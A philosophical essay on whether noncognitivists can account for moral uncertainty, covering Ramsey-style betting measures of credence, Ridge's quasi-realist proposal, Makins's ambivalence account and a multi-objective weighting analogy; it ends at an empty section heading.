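### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, asked what it means to hold a belief to two-thirds of certainty. He wanted to attach numbers to beliefs, and proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. The belief need not lead to any action, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. He rejected the idea that the number measures a feeling of conviction, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take most for granted.

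In one of Ramsey's examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks, but isn't sure, that one of the roads is the right one. He sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will walk to check. Suppose that reaching the right destination instead of the wrong one is worth 10 to him, and that he would give up at most 2 to make the detour. Asking saves him from a loss of 10 if he is on the wrong road, so he must think there is a 0.2 chance that he is, which makes his confidence in his road 0.8.

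Ramsey thought the traditional method of measuring someone's confidence by offering them a bet was sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. His own method uses only preferences between options and has three steps.

The first step is to find a claim that the person thinks is as likely as not and whose truth she doesn't care about. Ramsey calls claims that meet the second condition "ethically neutral", though he means nothing moral by the phrase. The claim that a coin will land heads usually meets both conditions. If she prefers an orange to an apple, but doesn't mind whether she gets the orange on heads and the apple on tails or the other way round, her credence in heads is 0.5.

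Next, we can use the coin to measure how much she values things. Suppose she is indifferent between $550 for certain and a toss that pays $1,000 on heads and $100 on tails. Then $550 lies halfway between $100 and $1,000 in value to her, as it does for anyone who values each extra dollar equally. A more cautious person might put the halfway point at $400.

Finally, offer her a choice between a sure thing and a gamble on the claim that interests us. When she is indifferent, her credence in the claim is

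(value of the sure thing − value of losing) ÷ (value of winning − value of losing).

### A gamble on lying

Ridge applies the method to a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't. If Ava values each dollar equally and is indifferent between the two options, her credence that lying is wrong is (500 − 100) ÷ (1,000 − 100) = 4/9, or about 0.44. If she prefers the gamble, her credence is higher. For the cautious person above, whose halfway point was $400, indifference between the gamble and a certain $400 would indicate a credence of 0.5, although a calculation from the dollar amounts alone would give 1/3.

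A gamble of this kind distinguishes Ann from Ben. Ann, who is 0.9 sure that eating eggs is wrong, would swap a gamble with the same prizes for no less than $910. Ben, who is 0.18 sure, would swap it for $262. How serious the wrong is doesn't affect the prizes, so it doesn't affect these amounts. Ridge treats importance as part of the judgement's content, as cognitivists do. On his hybrid view, a thing's importance is how highly it ranks by the standards that the person's basic moral outlook allows.

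The method also avoids the normalisation problem, because someone who is fully certain that torture is wrong treats "$1,000 if torture is wrong" as $1,000. General listlessness needn't affect the result either, since it can shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same proportion.

People often care whether a moral claim is true, which complicates using bets to measure their confidence in it. A habitual liar who wins $1,000 by betting that lying is wrong might enjoy the money less because winning means he has been doing wrong for years. Ramsey's method allows for this by using the value a person gives to each outcome as a whole. For the liar, the winning outcome is getting $1,000 in a world where lying is wrong.

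### Who pays out

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has ever been offered such a gamble or would know how to settle it. Two mathematicians can bet on an unproved conjecture because a proof or a counterexample would decide who had won, but it is unclear what would decide a bet on utilitarianism. Ridge agrees that most people have no preference between $500 and his gamble, and that it is unclear what having such a preference would involve.

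James Dreier raised this problem in a 2009 discussion on the philosophy blog PEA Soup. Ridge reports that Dreier thought neither realists nor quasi-realists could really explain what it is to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. Dreier was also the first to suggest that quasi-realists could say whatever realists say about certitude.

Ridge thinks both sides can do better, because betting doesn't require a bookmaker. A pedestrian who crosses the road bets her life that the drivers will stop at the red light. She only needs beliefs about what will happen to her if she crosses and they stop, and what will happen if they don't. To bet on a moral claim, then, a person needs to believe that something she cares about depends on both what she does and whether the claim is true, but nobody has to be able to check the claim.

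Religious believers have often thought that wrongdoers suffer in the afterlife. Suppose Hal believes this but isn't sure whether lying is wrong. Whenever he tells a lie, he is betting that it isn't. How much he would need to gain before taking that risk indicates how sure he is that lying isn't wrong.

For an atheist, Ridge suggests a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call a desire *de dicto*. A desire *de re* would be, for example, a wish to be honest held by someone who thinks that honesty is right. Only a *de dicto* desire would work here, because if Clara wanted to do the right thing only in the sense that she wanted to maximise happiness, her choices would show how sure she was that an act maximised happiness, but not her doubts about utilitarianism.

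When the stake is a desire to do right, the amount someone would pay to avoid an act again depends on how serious they think the wrong would be, as well as on their credence that the act is wrong. If Ann and Ben both want to avoid wrongdoing, and care more about avoiding worse wrongs, each might pay up to $18 to avoid eating eggs even though their credences differ. We can find those credences by asking what each would pay to avoid an act they are certain is wrong, and as seriously wrong as they suspect eating eggs is. If Ann would pay $20 and Ben would pay $100, their credences are 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 and 18 ÷ 100 = 0.18. A desire to do right can therefore serve as the stake, as long as we infer credences by comparing choices rather than from a single choice.

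Many people lack the beliefs or desires that these bets require, at least for some moral claims. Ridge therefore appeals to what they would choose if they had them. Of the situations in which Ava believes that a payoff depends on whether lying is wrong, we take the one most like the actual situation and ask what she would do there. Ridge doesn't tie this to one theory of credence. On one such theory, held by David Lewis and Donald Davidson, a person's credences are the ones that the best overall interpretation of her would assign, so no single choice settles what they are.

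### Pleasure and achievement

Smith asked noncognitivists to distinguish certitude from importance and to explain how each affects what people do. Ridge answers with a test case in which Jones can have either a particular pleasure or a particular achievement. Jones thinks that if both are good, they are equally good, but he is 0.9 confident that the pleasure is good and only 0.7 confident that the achievement is. We would ordinarily expect him to choose the pleasure.

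It isn't obvious that a noncognitivist can agree. If judging something good is being motivated to pursue it, and Jones rates the two as equally good, then his two motivations should be equally strong. Ridge says that a *de dicto* desire to do what is best breaks the tie. If we treat Jones's two doubts as independent, there is a 0.07 chance that only the achievement is good (0.1 × 0.7) and a 0.27 chance that only the pleasure is (0.9 × 0.3). So he has a 0.07 risk of missing what is best if he chooses the pleasure and a 0.27 risk if he chooses the achievement. If both are good or neither is, he does what is best whichever he chooses.

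In Ridge's second case, the difference in certitude is larger and there is also a small difference in value. Jones rates the life of a struggling artist as very slightly better than a life of pleasure, but he is 0.99 sure that pleasure is good and only 0.55 sure that achievement is. He has a slight direct preference for the artist's life, but his desire to do what is best will outweigh it unless that desire is very weak. Where neither option has a clear advantage, Ridge predicts only that Jones will feel torn, and he thinks common sense supports no stronger prediction.

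Smith complained that there is something fetishistic about wanting to do right as such. He thinks a good person cares directly about things like her friends and honesty. Ridge accepts that direct concern comes first, but thinks a rational person also needs the desire to do right as such when she is surer of one good than of another. This seems reasonable, because someone who cared about pleasure and achievement, but not about whether she was right to care about them, would have no reason to let her doubts about them affect her choices.

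The account works less well at low levels of confidence. Suppose Jones is only 0.1 sure that achievement is good. He doesn't judge it good, so presumably he has no direct motivation to pursue it, and any weight he gives it must come from his desire to do what is best. If his confidence rises gradually to 0.55, a direct motivation appears at full strength somewhere along the way, although nothing else has changed. Ridge could reply that direct motivation grows with confidence, but he would then be tying certitude to the strength of a desire, as he did in his abandoned 2007 account.

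### When a bet changes the confidence it measures

Ramsey noticed that offering someone a bet may change her mind. He compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that the problem is serious enough to show that degrees of belief are not dispositions to bet.

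Someone may be fairly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he bet on it, he might lie awake trying to win. In other cases the offer itself is informative, because a bookmaker who is keen to bet may know something the bettor doesn't. A person's willingness to bet can differ from her credence even when the offer tells her nothing. In a case from Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, she knows that if a fair coin lands heads, someone will secretly have replaced all the money in the bet with forgeries. Her credence in heads is still 0.5, but she won't bet on heads at even odds.

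Moral bets avoid the first sort of interference better than most bets, because betting that lying is wrong does not affect whether it is wrong. But the beliefs that make moral bets possible can interfere badly. Suppose Ava is an atheist. The most similar situation in which she believes that liars will suffer after death if lying is wrong may be one in which she grew up religious and learned that lying is a sin. Her choices there would show how sure she would be if she were religious, rather than how sure she is now. Ridge admits that this can happen, and hopes to avoid the worst of it by choosing beliefs that fit the person, such as an atheist's belief that her own desire to do right is at stake.

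The beliefs about payoffs also come in degrees. If Hal is 0.8 sure that lying is wrong and 0.5 sure that he will suffer for lying if it is wrong, he will act as if there were a 0.4 chance that lying will make him suffer. To recover the 0.8, we need to know the 0.5, and measuring that takes another bet, which depends on further beliefs about payoffs. Ridge takes this threat of circularity from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. He replies, as he does to the problem of interference, that realists who use bets to explain credence face it too. If they find a solution, quasi-realists can use it, and if there is no solution, the idea of credence may itself be confused.

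Whether quasi-realists can borrow the solution depends on what it is. One proposal is that offering a bet removes a disposition that was there before, much as a circuit-breaker stops a wire from conducting when something touches it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive but doubt that a disposition could be subject to such pervasive interference. Sebastian Enqvist instead imagines a counterpart of the person in another world who bets on events in ours and so can't affect them. Quasi-realists could adopt either proposal. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that such constructions rely on a prior understanding of what degrees of belief are, since we know which imaginary bets to count only because we already know which credences they should match.

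They suggest a different account, on which beliefs are internal states with two functions, guiding behaviour (including betting) and tracking how things are. Ridge says that quasi-realists can accept a functional account of credence, and Blackburn describes his own view as a kind of functionalism. Quasi-realists can accept the first function, but the second is harder for them because, on their view, moral judgements don't have the function of representing moral facts. A quasi-realist can say that her moral beliefs track the moral truth, but she takes this to be a further moral claim, so it can't help explain what her moral beliefs are. If a degree of belief must have both functions, realists have an account of moral credence that quasi-realists can't simply adopt.

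### Where realists may have the advantage

In *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020) reject Ridge's claim that the two sides are equally well placed. They argue that his account of certitude faces severe difficulties that cognitivists do not face.

Ridge acknowledges one difference between realists and quasi-realists. Realists hold that moral and factual beliefs differ only in what they are about, so they know in advance that any correct theory of factual credence will also cover moral credence. Quasi-realists think that moral beliefs are a different kind of state, so they have to check whether each theory fits. Ridge doesn't regard this as a deep objection to quasi-realism, because quasi-realists have always expected to have to explain features of moral thought that realists can take for granted.

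He also concedes that his defence depends on a dispute about belief in general. People speak of believing things outright as well as of being more or less confident in them. Some philosophers think that outright belief is just confidence above some threshold. A standard objection is that, in a large enough lottery, a person would then count as believing of each ticket that it will lose, though she knows that one will win. Others think that outright belief and confidence are separate states, and must explain why a single mind should have two systems for making decisions and what happens when they conflict.

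Ridge says that quasi-realism fits only the second view well. Quasi-realists have described what it is to settle a moral question, for instance by adopting a plan, and we settle questions by forming outright beliefs. If outright belief is just high credence, quasi-realists should have started with credence. If it is separate, their theory of moral judgement doesn't yet apply to someone like Nora, who hasn't settled whether boiling an animal that feels pain is wrong. The betting account describes how she would choose, but it gives no evident role to a plan or an attitude of disapproval.

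A noncognitivist has to explain how a moral attitude can lead someone to expect a payoff, even when she has made up her mind. Suppose Ava is certain that lying is wrong, and a wholly reliable source tells her that she has $1,000 in a new bank account if lying is wrong. She should conclude that she has $1,000. A cognitivist sees her inferring this from two other beliefs, but for the noncognitivist, she expects to find money in the bank because she disapproves of lying. This raises the same worry about wishful thinking as the report from Nora's sister. Every bet here depends on such a step, because nobody would choose the gamble on lying over a smaller sure sum unless her attitude to lying affected how much money she expected to get.

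Ridge can say that a solution to the Frege–Geach problem will cover these inferences, and his conclusion does assume that there is one. But the solution would have to do more than show that it is inconsistent to disapprove of lying, accept the conditional and deny having the money, because Ava could also restore consistency by ceasing to disapprove of lying. The noncognitivist needs to explain why it is reasonable for her to change her view of her bank balance instead. Such an explanation is a lot to assume, since Ridge uses these inferences to say what certitude is.

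### Hoping, wishing and supposing

Betting on a moral claim also requires attitudes that noncognitivists have rarely discussed. The atheist must want to do whatever is right and must consider what would follow if lying were wrong. Someone in doubt may also wonder whether lying is wrong, suspect that it is, or hope that it isn't.

Shiller, in *The Problem of Other Attitudes*, argues that Smith noticed only one part of a general gap. He describes a man who lies to spare his wife distress, knowing all the relevant facts but not whether lying is right, and afterwards hopes he did the right thing. Another person could pay a ransom for someone she loves, but thinks it would be wrong because the kidnappers would use the money to do worse. She wishes her special duties to her loved one made paying permissible. A cognitivist says these people have ordinary hopes and wishes about moral matters. Noncognitivists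 have explained moral judgement by its power to motivate, but that explanation doesn't extend to hopes, wishes and suppositions. Wishing it were permissible to pay needn't make anyone more inclined to pay, and supposing for the sake of argument that eating shellfish is wrong doesn't make anyone less inclined to eat it.

Noncognitivists therefore have to explain what each of these attitudes is, what makes all of them moral, and why every attitude people can take to ordinary facts has a moral counterpart. Shiller points out that fear, for example, has no matching family of fear-hopes and fear-wishes. People can hope that a film will be frightening, but that is an ordinary hope about the film's effect on them.

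The accounts of certitude in earlier sections don't extend well to other attitudes, such as hoping and wishing. On a hybrid view, hoping that a lie was right might be hoping that it had some property one approves of. But a person can wish it weren't wrong to favour her friends over strangers without wishing that favouring them had any different non-moral property. On Schroeder's view, hoping that a lie was wrong might be hoping that people blame the liar, yet someone can easily have the first hope without the second.

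Ridge's bets may help with part of this. On a common analysis, hoping for something involves wanting it while being unsure of it, and the betting account could account for the unsureness but not the wanting. Ridge does analyse one such want, the desire to do the right thing, as a basic moral outlook combined with a desire to act as required by any standard the outlook doesn't rule out. This is some progress, but it covers a desire to act, and the woman who wishes she were permitted to pay the ransom has no corresponding action to perform. Shiller doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble, but Ridge can't treat it as a separate task for later, because his bets can't measure anything without the abstract desire and the conditional belief.

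### Saying everything that realists say

The better Ridge's strategy works, the less clear it is what quasi-realists still deny. They say that moral judgements are beliefs, that some of them are true, and that people hold them with ordinary credences. *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism* (Lillehammer and Möller 2025) describes a familiar dilemma, in which quasi-realism seems to collapse into realism if its defenders manage to say everything realists say, and fails to achieve its aim if they don't.

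Dreier proposed in 2004 that cognitivists and noncognitivists differ in how they explain moral judgement. In a passage Shiller quotes, Dreier says that noncognitivists can tell us what it is to make such a judgement without mentioning moral properties, because they need to mention only a state whose role is more like that of desire. By this test, Ridge's account of certitude isn't yet either cognitivist or noncognitivist. It describes Ava as choosing a gamble that she believes will pay if lying is wrong, so its description of her belief uses the word "wrong". Whether we can remove that word depends on whether a noncognitivist can explain the conditional belief.

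*Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) suggests that the remaining difference between expressivism and realism may be unimportant, at least if the realism is reductive. Reductive realists think that wrongness is a property we could also describe in non-moral terms. In the simple version that Streumer uses, calling lying wrong ascribes to it the property of being disapproved of by whoever is assessing the claim. He argues that reductive realists can use the same strategies as quasi-realists. For example, quasi-realists say that "I might be wrong about lying" expresses approval of being willing to revise one's attitudes in response to new information. Reductive realists can say that it ascribes a property that consists in the speaker's having that approval.

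Streumer then imagines two communities that are exactly alike, except that expressivism is true of one and this reductive realism is true of the other. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences, call the same ones true and draw the same inferences. He argues that if you lived in one of them, you could never find out which it was.

Moral uncertainty makes it harder to keep the two communities alike. In the second, wondering whether lying is wrong seems to be wondering whether one disapproves of it. Ava could then end her doubt by finding out what her attitudes were, and Schwarz made a similar objection to Beddor's later theory. In the first community, she could still be in doubt even if she knew her own mind perfectly. A reductive realist could presumably make the communities alike again by copying Ridge as well, and saying that "lying is probably wrong" ascribes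 a property that consists in the speaker's willingness to bet. But he would then face the same problems as Ridge, including having to make sense of betting on a moral claim.

In earlier work, Streumer went further and argued that nobody can believe a completely successful quasi-realism. Robust realists, who think moral properties can't be described in non-moral terms, also deny that moral claims express desire-like attitudes. A thoroughgoing quasi-realist would interpret even that denial as expressing an attitude and then accept it. She would eventually accept everything robust realists accept, and so become one. Lillehammer and Möller reply that people can believe quasi-realism by believing that the programme can succeed. They add that someone who ends up using all the realist's sentences hasn't become a realist in the original sense, because if quasi-realism is true, those sentences express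 attitudes, whatever she thinks they express.

Lillehammer and Möller conclude that complete success would undo the distinction. There would be no deeper sense in which moral judgements were or weren't beliefs, and both realism and quasi-realism, as philosophers have traditionally understood them, would be false. They recommend a form of pragmatism that asks what people do with words such as "true" and "real". For instance, someone might insist that there is a truth about euthanasia to stop others from giving up on the argument too soon.

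If they are right, Smith's argument does not apply to a completely successful quasi-realist, because he aimed it at people who contrast moral judgements with beliefs. But she would also have given up that contrast, which was the point of being a noncognitivist. Ridge keeps it by saying that some beliefs represent the world and others, including moral ones, do not. So he still has to explain why a belief that does not represent the world should lead Ava to expect $1,000 in the bank.

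## Moral doubt as conflict between attitudes

Ridge's bets depend on an inference that noncognitivists have trouble explaining. Makins starts from the more familiar experience of being pulled in two directions. He thinks Smith overlooked that desires, besides varying in strength and stability, can conflict with one another to varying degrees. On his account, moral doubt consists in this conflict, so noncognitivists don't have to add a belief to the moral attitude or divide it into two parts.

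### Separate scales for and against

Makins treats Smith's premise about desires as an empirical claim and checks it against social psychology. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists agreed with Smith. They measured an attitude by asking people to mark a point on a line running from "bad" to "good", or from "unfavourable" to "favourable". Someone who marks the middle may have no feelings about the matter or strong feelings on both sides.

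Makins takes an example of strong conflicting feelings from Plato's *Republic*. Leontius passes some corpses outside the walls of Athens. He wants to look at them, but the idea also disgusts him. He covers his eyes for a while, then gives in and runs up to the bodies. A mark in the middle of the line would describe him badly, because someone who didn't care about the corpses at all would put her mark in the same place.

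In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring an attitude with two questions, one about its positive side and one about its negative side, instead of a single two-ended scale. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, used questions of this kind with 100 German students who had read a short description of a fictitious person. The students rated how positive their evaluation of the person was, considering only their positive beliefs and feelings, and then did the same for the negative side. Two low ratings indicate indifference, and two high ratings indicate ambivalence. Two-ended scales are still in use, and *Let's not be indifferent about robots* describes how neutral ratings on them can hide ambivalent attitudes.

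Makins defines ambivalence in terms of reasons for action, because philosophers usually hold that a desire gives a person some reason to act. A person is ambivalent between two options if:

- something motivates her to take one of them
- something motivates her to take the other
- she can't take both

A person's competing reasons don't have to be good, but they do have to motivate her. The stronger and more evenly balanced they are, the more ambivalent she is. Her ambivalence is moral only if the reasons come from her moral judgements, which allows Makins to distinguish moral doubt from temptation. If Clara is morally opposed to eating meat but loves bacon, she is torn about eating it without being morally unsure.

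### Sartre's student

Makins's main example comes from a lecture Jean-Paul Sartre gave after the Second World War. During the occupation of France, one of Sartre's students was deciding whether to leave home and join the Free French Forces. He wanted to fight the Nazis and avenge his brother, whom they had killed. But he was his mother's only surviving child, and his leaving would have devastated her.

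A cognitivist would say that the student divides his credence between the claims that he ought to go and that he ought to stay. Makins says that the student has strong moral attitudes on both sides and can't act on both. He thinks this describes the student's experience at least as well, since the student feels torn, and not just unsure as he might be about tomorrow's weather.

Makins argues that the student may know perfectly well that he wants to stay with his mother and that he wants to fight, and still be in doubt, so his doubt need not be about what he really wants. Makins adds that noncognitivists usually accept a Humean view of motivation, on which people act on their desires and on beliefs about how to satisfy them. If moral doubt were doubt about one's own desires, people would instead be moved by their beliefs about what they wanted. Beddor's Ana, who believes her psychoanalyst's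 account of her desires but still wants to save the drowning child, shows why a noncognitivist should avoid this consequence.

The two kinds of doubt often occur together. In *Individual differences in feelings of certainty surrounding mixed emotions*, Vaccaro, Shakthivel and colleagues (2025) showed bittersweet film clips to 140 students and asked how certain they were about how each clip had made them feel. The more mixed the students' feelings were, the less certain they tended to be, and a second study with 311 people had the same result. But this is only a tendency, and Makins's point holds if even one person is clear about his conflicting desires and still morally unsure.

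### Murder and a polite lie

Makins argues that ambivalence can vary independently enough of the strength of attitudes to represent certitude. People have far stronger reasons against murder than against lying to be polite, but they are more ambivalent about the lie because the reasons for and against it are closer in strength. He doesn't adopt a numerical measure of ambivalence, though psychologists have several. One of the most common, the Griffin index, takes the mean strength of the two conflicting attitudes and subtracts the difference between their strengths.

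| | Reasons for | Reasons against | Mean | Difference | Ambivalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| A polite lie | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The index matches Makins's judgments about these cases and his remark that stronger reasons against murder would make a person less ambivalent about it. If the 10 rose to 12, the index would fall from −5 to −6.

A problem arises when the reasons on both sides become stronger together. Suppose someone learns that a friend's job depends on the polite lie and that a stranger will lose money because of it, so that the strengths rise from 4 and 5 to 8 and 9. The index then rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Makins accepts this sort of result, saying that if we learned of further considerations both for and against lying, we would expect the matter to seem more important and our certitude to fall. That may often happen, but a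 person can also discover that a question is more serious than she thought and remain exactly as unsure of the answer.

The reverse case, in which the student comes to care less, is worse. Suppose his reasons for going and staying have strengths of 10 and 9, which gives an index of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. He then becomes depressed and cares half as much about everything. The strengths are now 5 and 4.5, and the index is 4.25. By this measure, his doubt has halved, but he is no closer to knowing what he ought to do. The same problem arises without the index, because Makins's own definition makes ambivalence depend on the strength of the competing reasons as well as their balance.

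A defender could measure balance alone, for instance by dividing the weaker side by the stronger. This gives 0.9 both before and after the depression. It also fixes the Griffin index's lack of a maximum, since the ratio can't exceed 1. But any attitude with nothing against it would then score 0, which counts as complete certainty. Someone with a faint distaste for gossip, who has never thought of anything in its favour, would be as certain that gossip is wrong as most people are that torture is.

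### Ambivalence and action

Smith held that a rational person's motivation varies with her certitude, so whatever plays the role of certitude has to affect what people do. Makins cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use in which attitudes predicted behaviour less well when people were ambivalent.

Later work supports him, though the effects are fairly small. *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,714 adolescents in Shanghai three times, about two weeks apart. Students who thought well of exercise at the start generally had a stronger intention to exercise two weeks later. Each extra point of favourable attitude went with 0.67 of a point more intention among students who felt little ambivalence, but with 0.49, about 27 per cent less, among those who felt a lot.

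It is less clear that ambivalence itself is responsible. Conner, Wilding and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence*, examined people whose thoughts and feelings about diet, smoking or exercise conflicted, such as someone who thinks exercise is good for her but hates it. In three studies, this ambivalence weakened the link between attitude and behaviour. But the effect disappeared once they controlled for the size of the gap between thoughts and feelings, which can be large even when both are favourable. Their measure covers only conflict between thought and feeling, so the result doesn't settle the matter for conflicting moral attitudes like the student's, each of which may involve both.

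Even a strong link between ambivalence and behaviour would not show that ambivalence and uncertainty are the same state. Psychologists also ask people directly how certain they are of their attitudes, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a review of research on how intentions lead to action, reports that attitudes held with more certainty predict behaviour better. So ambivalence and uncertainty both make people less likely to act on an attitude, but different states can have the same effect, as tiredness and drunkenness both make people drive badly.

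### Sure that two duties clash

Surveys that measure certainty and ambivalence separately give some reason to think they are different states. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, used data on registered voters in Florida whom interviewers asked about abortion early in 1999 and again that June. The voters also reported how certain they were of their position and whether they had mixed feelings and beliefs about abortion. About a quarter of the 418 voters analyzed gave a different answer the second time.

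Certainty and ambivalence interacted in the Florida data, which suggests that certainty is not simply the absence of ambivalence. The same researchers had found this interaction in three earlier studies, on organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney. Greater certainty went with greater stability among people whose attitudes were clearly for or against, but with more change among people whose attitudes were very mixed. Luttrell and colleagues point out that people can be confident of an ambivalent attitude if they have thought about an issue for a long time and concluded that both sides have merit. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that this is especially common in morally complex cases. They also cite experiments that changed people's certainty without changing their ambivalence.

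Makins could answer that a voter who is certain that both sides have merit may still be quite unsure whether abortion is wrong, and that Makins wants to explain only the judgement about wrongness. The survey asked how certain people were of their position, which someone with mixed views could take to mean either judgement.

The answer doesn't help with a slightly different student. Suppose he is certain that he has equally strong duties to his mother and to France, and that he will fail in one of them whatever he does. He has no doubt about what morality requires of him, and further argument or advice would tell him nothing he doesn't already believe. Yet his reasons are strong and perfectly balanced, so on Makins's account his moral doubt could hardly be greater.

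Makins considers the objection that ambivalence exists in addition to uncertainty. Beliefs can conflict too, so a cognitivist could say that moral beliefs have both a degree of confidence and a degree of ambivalence. Desires would then still have one feature fewer than moral beliefs, even with ambivalence added. Makins replies that Smith's problem was that desires seem to have less structure than moral judgements, not that they have less structure than beliefs. He argues that a noncognitivist has no reason to expect moral judgements to share every feature of beliefs, and he asks for evidence that moral judgements themselves have both features.

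This is the right thing to ask for, but the two students seem to provide it. One hesitates, in Sartre's phrase, "between two kinds of morality", and thinks that one of them may be mistaken. The other accepts both duties and is miserable about it. They can be equally torn, so if they differ in how sure they are, ambivalence doesn't capture the difference.

### Unsure without feeling torn

People can also be in moral doubt without feeling any conflict. Rosa knows a lot about insects but has no feelings about them, and she puts down ant powder every summer without hesitating. A friend has given her an argument that insects matter morally. She can't find a mistake in it, though she suspects there is one. If asked, she would say there is perhaps a one in ten chance that killing ants is seriously wrong. If she became convinced that it is, she would stop using the powder.

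Rosa would give two low ratings on Kaplan's two scales, which he wanted to use to separate indifference from ambivalence. By that test she is indifferent, but she is also unsure. Makins could say that the friend's argument gives her a reason to spare the ants, but his definition requires a reason that motivates her, and at present this one doesn't. He also allows reasons for having an attitude, as opposed to reasons for acting. But if the argument gives Rosa a reason to disapprove of killing ants only in the sense that it makes killing them more likely to be wrong, his account presupposes the moral doubt he was trying to explain.

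Doubts like Rosa's often involve no opposing moral attitude. If killing ants isn't wrong, it is permissible, and thinking an act permissible gives nobody a reason to do it. Ben, who was 0.18 sure that eating eggs is a serious wrong, has the same sort of doubt. He may like omelettes, but that isn't a moral attitude, and if he stopped liking them he would be no surer that eating eggs is wrong. Sartre's student suits Makins's account unusually well because both options seem to him to be duties.

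Makins sets aside some cases, such as MacAskill and Ord's example of someone with credence 0.6 in hedonic utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist view. He replies that hardly anyone apart from a few moral philosophers thinks about morality by assigning credences to theories, and that anyone who does has misunderstood what moral judgements are. He may be right that few people think this way. But Rosa can wonder about ants without a theory, and it would be harsh to tell her that she isn't really wondering.

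His discussion of facts raises the same difficulty. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain has some reason to take an umbrella and some reason to leave it at home, so her uncertainty makes her ambivalent. Makins rightly says that if she would take the umbrella in any weather, her uncertainty about the rain is irrelevant to her decision, but she is still uncertain. It is also hard to compare moral certitude with certitude about facts in this way, because her ambivalence about the umbrella depends on how much she minds getting wet and how much she dislikes carrying things. We therefore can't use it to judge whether she is surer of rain than the student is of his duty to stay.

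### Weighing theories and weighing aims

Makins ends by asking what a person should do when she is ambivalent about what to do. Decision theorists have studied the similar question of how to choose when one has several aims and no option is best for all of them. Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, argue that noncognitivists should use the formal analogy between such "multi-objective" problems and moral uncertainty. They think the analogy can explain how the mental state behind our talk of moral uncertainty could be noncognitive.

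The cognitivist's side of the analogy is a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule that a morally uncertain person should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To find this for an option A, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

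EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory i, CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory, and Σ means she adds up the products for all the theories. The rule is modelled on the usual advice about factual uncertainty, which is to maximise expected utility.

A council that is choosing a site for a hospital has a different problem. It may know everything about the sites, but it wants the hospital to be cheap, quiet and easy to reach, and no site is best in all three respects. A common method is to score each site for each aim, give each aim a weight, and add up the weighted scores:

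V(A) = Σ wⱼ × sⱼ(A)

Here wⱼ is the weight of aim j and sⱼ(A) is how well A serves that aim. The two formulas have the same form, with weights in place of credences and aims in place of theories.

Sartre's student can use either. A cognitivist would read each row of the table below as a moral theory and its weight as the student's credence in that theory, while a noncognitivist would read each row as something the student cares about.

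| | Weight | Stay at home | Join the Free French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to his mother | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Loyalty to France | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Staying gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and leaving gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so on either reading he should stay. Since the arithmetic is the same, the two readings will rank the options the same way whatever numbers we put in.

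The analogy gives noncognitivists several things that Makins's account lacks. The formula represents importance and certitude separately, as scores and weights. If the weights always add up to 1, full certainty means giving all the weight to one aim, and a loss of interest that shrinks every concern in proportion doesn't change the weights. The student's weights would also stay divided if he knew every non-moral fact, as fundamental moral uncertainty requires. And nobody doubts that people can care about several things at once.

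### One table, two states of mind

The student who is certain that his duties clash can use the same table. He gives his mother 0.6 of the weight and France 0.4 because he thinks that both loyalties matter and that one matters somewhat more. A cognitivist can distinguish him from the student who is hesitating between two kinds of morality. The certain student has credence 1 in a single theory that contains both duties, while the hesitating student has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. The multi-objective reading describes both students in the same way, as having two aims with these weights.

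The two students would behave differently. The student who is sure of both duties will feel that he has wronged his mother if he leaves her. The uncertain student will fear that he may have wronged her, and would very much want to talk to someone wiser before leaving. A defender of the account could try to use this difference, perhaps by saying that being uncertain consists in having weights that one is ready to revise. A good argument would then move the uncertain student's weights towards 1 and 0, but leave the other student's weights where they are.

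But readiness to revise is just robustness under another name. The moral dogmatist is unsure about euthanasia, but his weights would stay fixed, so this proposal classes him with the student who is certain of both duties. The defender could say instead that an uncertain person *regards* his weights as open to correction. But the defender would then have to explain what correct weights are without mentioning moral facts, and quasi-realists' difficulties in allowing for moral error suggest that this will be hard.

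This account also has trouble with Rosa's case. If giving ants a one in ten chance of mattering means putting a weight of 0.1 on their welfare, she should already be making some small effort to spare them, at least when she would lose nothing by it, but she isn't. If the weight is 0, she should be certain that ants don't matter. A cognitivist can say that she has a credence of 0.1 that happens not to motivate her, and may add that it should.

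### Weights and units

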